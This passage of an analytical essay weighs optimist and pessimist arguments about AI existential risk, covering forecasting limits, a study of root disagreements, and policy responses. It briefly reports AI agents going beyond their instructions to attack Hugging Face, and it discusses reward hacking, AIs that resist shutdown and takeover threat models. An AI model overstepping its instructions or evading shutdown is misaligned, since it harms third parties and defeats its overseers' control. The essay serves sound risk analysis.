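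In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters have no similar past events to count, no agreed theory to calculate from and no track record on events this rare. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 0.4 percent among skilled general forecasters, compared with 3 percent among AI experts.

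Experience would be a slow way to find out who was right. If a hundred comparable and independent dangers each had a 3 percent chance of happening, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that none of them happened. Nobody could learn from even one case of human extinction, because nobody would survive it. This lack of experience makes low estimates just as unreliable as high ones, so it is no reason to treat the risk as small.

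### What weaker systems can test

People can test a prediction about an outcome without knowing how that outcome would come about. Chess players have tested the claim that a much stronger player will win, and it held up in ordinary games but not always when the stronger player started without a knight. Researchers can similarly test whether AI agents with different goals seek the same means, or whether they go beyond what their instructions allow.

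Eight months after the Mechanize essay, OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions and attacked Hugging Face. Both sides can claim the attack as support. It fits Bostrom's argument about instrumental convergence, but Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score by cheating, as one of the most plausible future risks because existing systems already did it. The attack is relevant to judging how safe current agents are, but it gives little reason to prefer one theory over the other.

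A more useful test would be one where the two sides predict different outcomes. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to keep finding and fixing problems as AI improves, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They also expect a long middle stage in which AIs, like Microsoft, would be hard to shut down but unable to take over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares expect fixes that work on a weak AI to fail on one strong enough to defeat humanity, and they say people will get only one try.

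If serious failures became rarer as models grew more capable, and researchers could show that the models weren't merely hiding them, that would support Barnett and colleagues' view. Old failures that kept returning in new forms, as the ring attack did against KataGo, would instead support Yudkowsky and Soares. Neither result would settle whether fixes would keep working on an AI that could defeat humanity, because neither belief has been tested on one.

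### Where the reasoning parts

Koçak and colleagues compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk from AI, drawn from podcast interviews. In 82 percent of the pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible. The researchers then looked for root disagreements, which don't depend on any other disagreement, and compared them with the kinds of claims the speakers made.

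| Kind of claim | Share of all the claims | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

People disagree most about causes, which is a large part of why evidence does so little to bring their views closer. Astronomers agree on how an asteroid would cause damage, so a better measurement of its path moves all their estimates in the same direction. But two people who disagree about how an AI's motives form can watch the same incident and each become more confident in their own view.

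Koçak and colleagues describe the main divide between optimists and pessimists as design versus emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as something its makers design and can therefore control, and which lacks the drives that evolution gave animals. Pessimists tend to see it as a process whose abilities and failures go beyond what its makers can foresee. Difficulty in identifying how AI could cause human extinction is therefore a good sign on the optimists' view, but is to be expected on the pessimists' view.

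Koçak and colleagues traced four of the disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy to one question, whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation by other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also argues that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. Yampolskiy compares controlling a superintelligence permanently to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more.

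LeCun also predicts an outcome without a mechanism, since his argument from history relies on countermeasures that nobody has described yet. Anyone who asks Yampolskiy to name the weapon should hold LeCun to the same standard.

### What each side would do

People who think the named routes account for most of the risk have good reason to block them one at a time. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and monitor factories that could make potent greenhouse gases. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk from AI were negligible. DNA screening is one such policy because it would also hinder human attackers. One critic asked why they didn't also require policies to be adequate if the risk is high.

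With a starting risk of 10 percent, perfect defences against the named routes would reduce the risk by up to 6 percentage points if those routes accounted for 60 percent of it, but by only 1 point if they accounted for 10 percent.

Someone who thinks unidentified routes to extinction carry more of the risk than identified ones would do better to work on blocking what many routes require. After the Browns Ferry fire, American regulators required nuclear plants to separate the cables of backup systems or protect them with fire barriers. The rule guards against fire from any cause, so regulators did not need to foresee each one. The equivalent for AI would be to keep power stations and chip factories dependent on human workers, which would hinder any route that needs machines able to maintain themselves.

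Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree not to build a superintelligence. For as long as it held, the agreement would protect people from every way such an AI might harm them, including ways no one has identified. People would also lose whatever good a superintelligence might do. Barnett and colleagues would add that the agreement rules out the usual way of making a technology safe, which is to release it, see what goes wrong and fix it.

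Developers might try to improve and test AI only up to the point where it could defeat humanity, but they would have to know where that point was. People who can't name the ways humanity could go extinct will also have trouble saying which new ability would make one of them possible.
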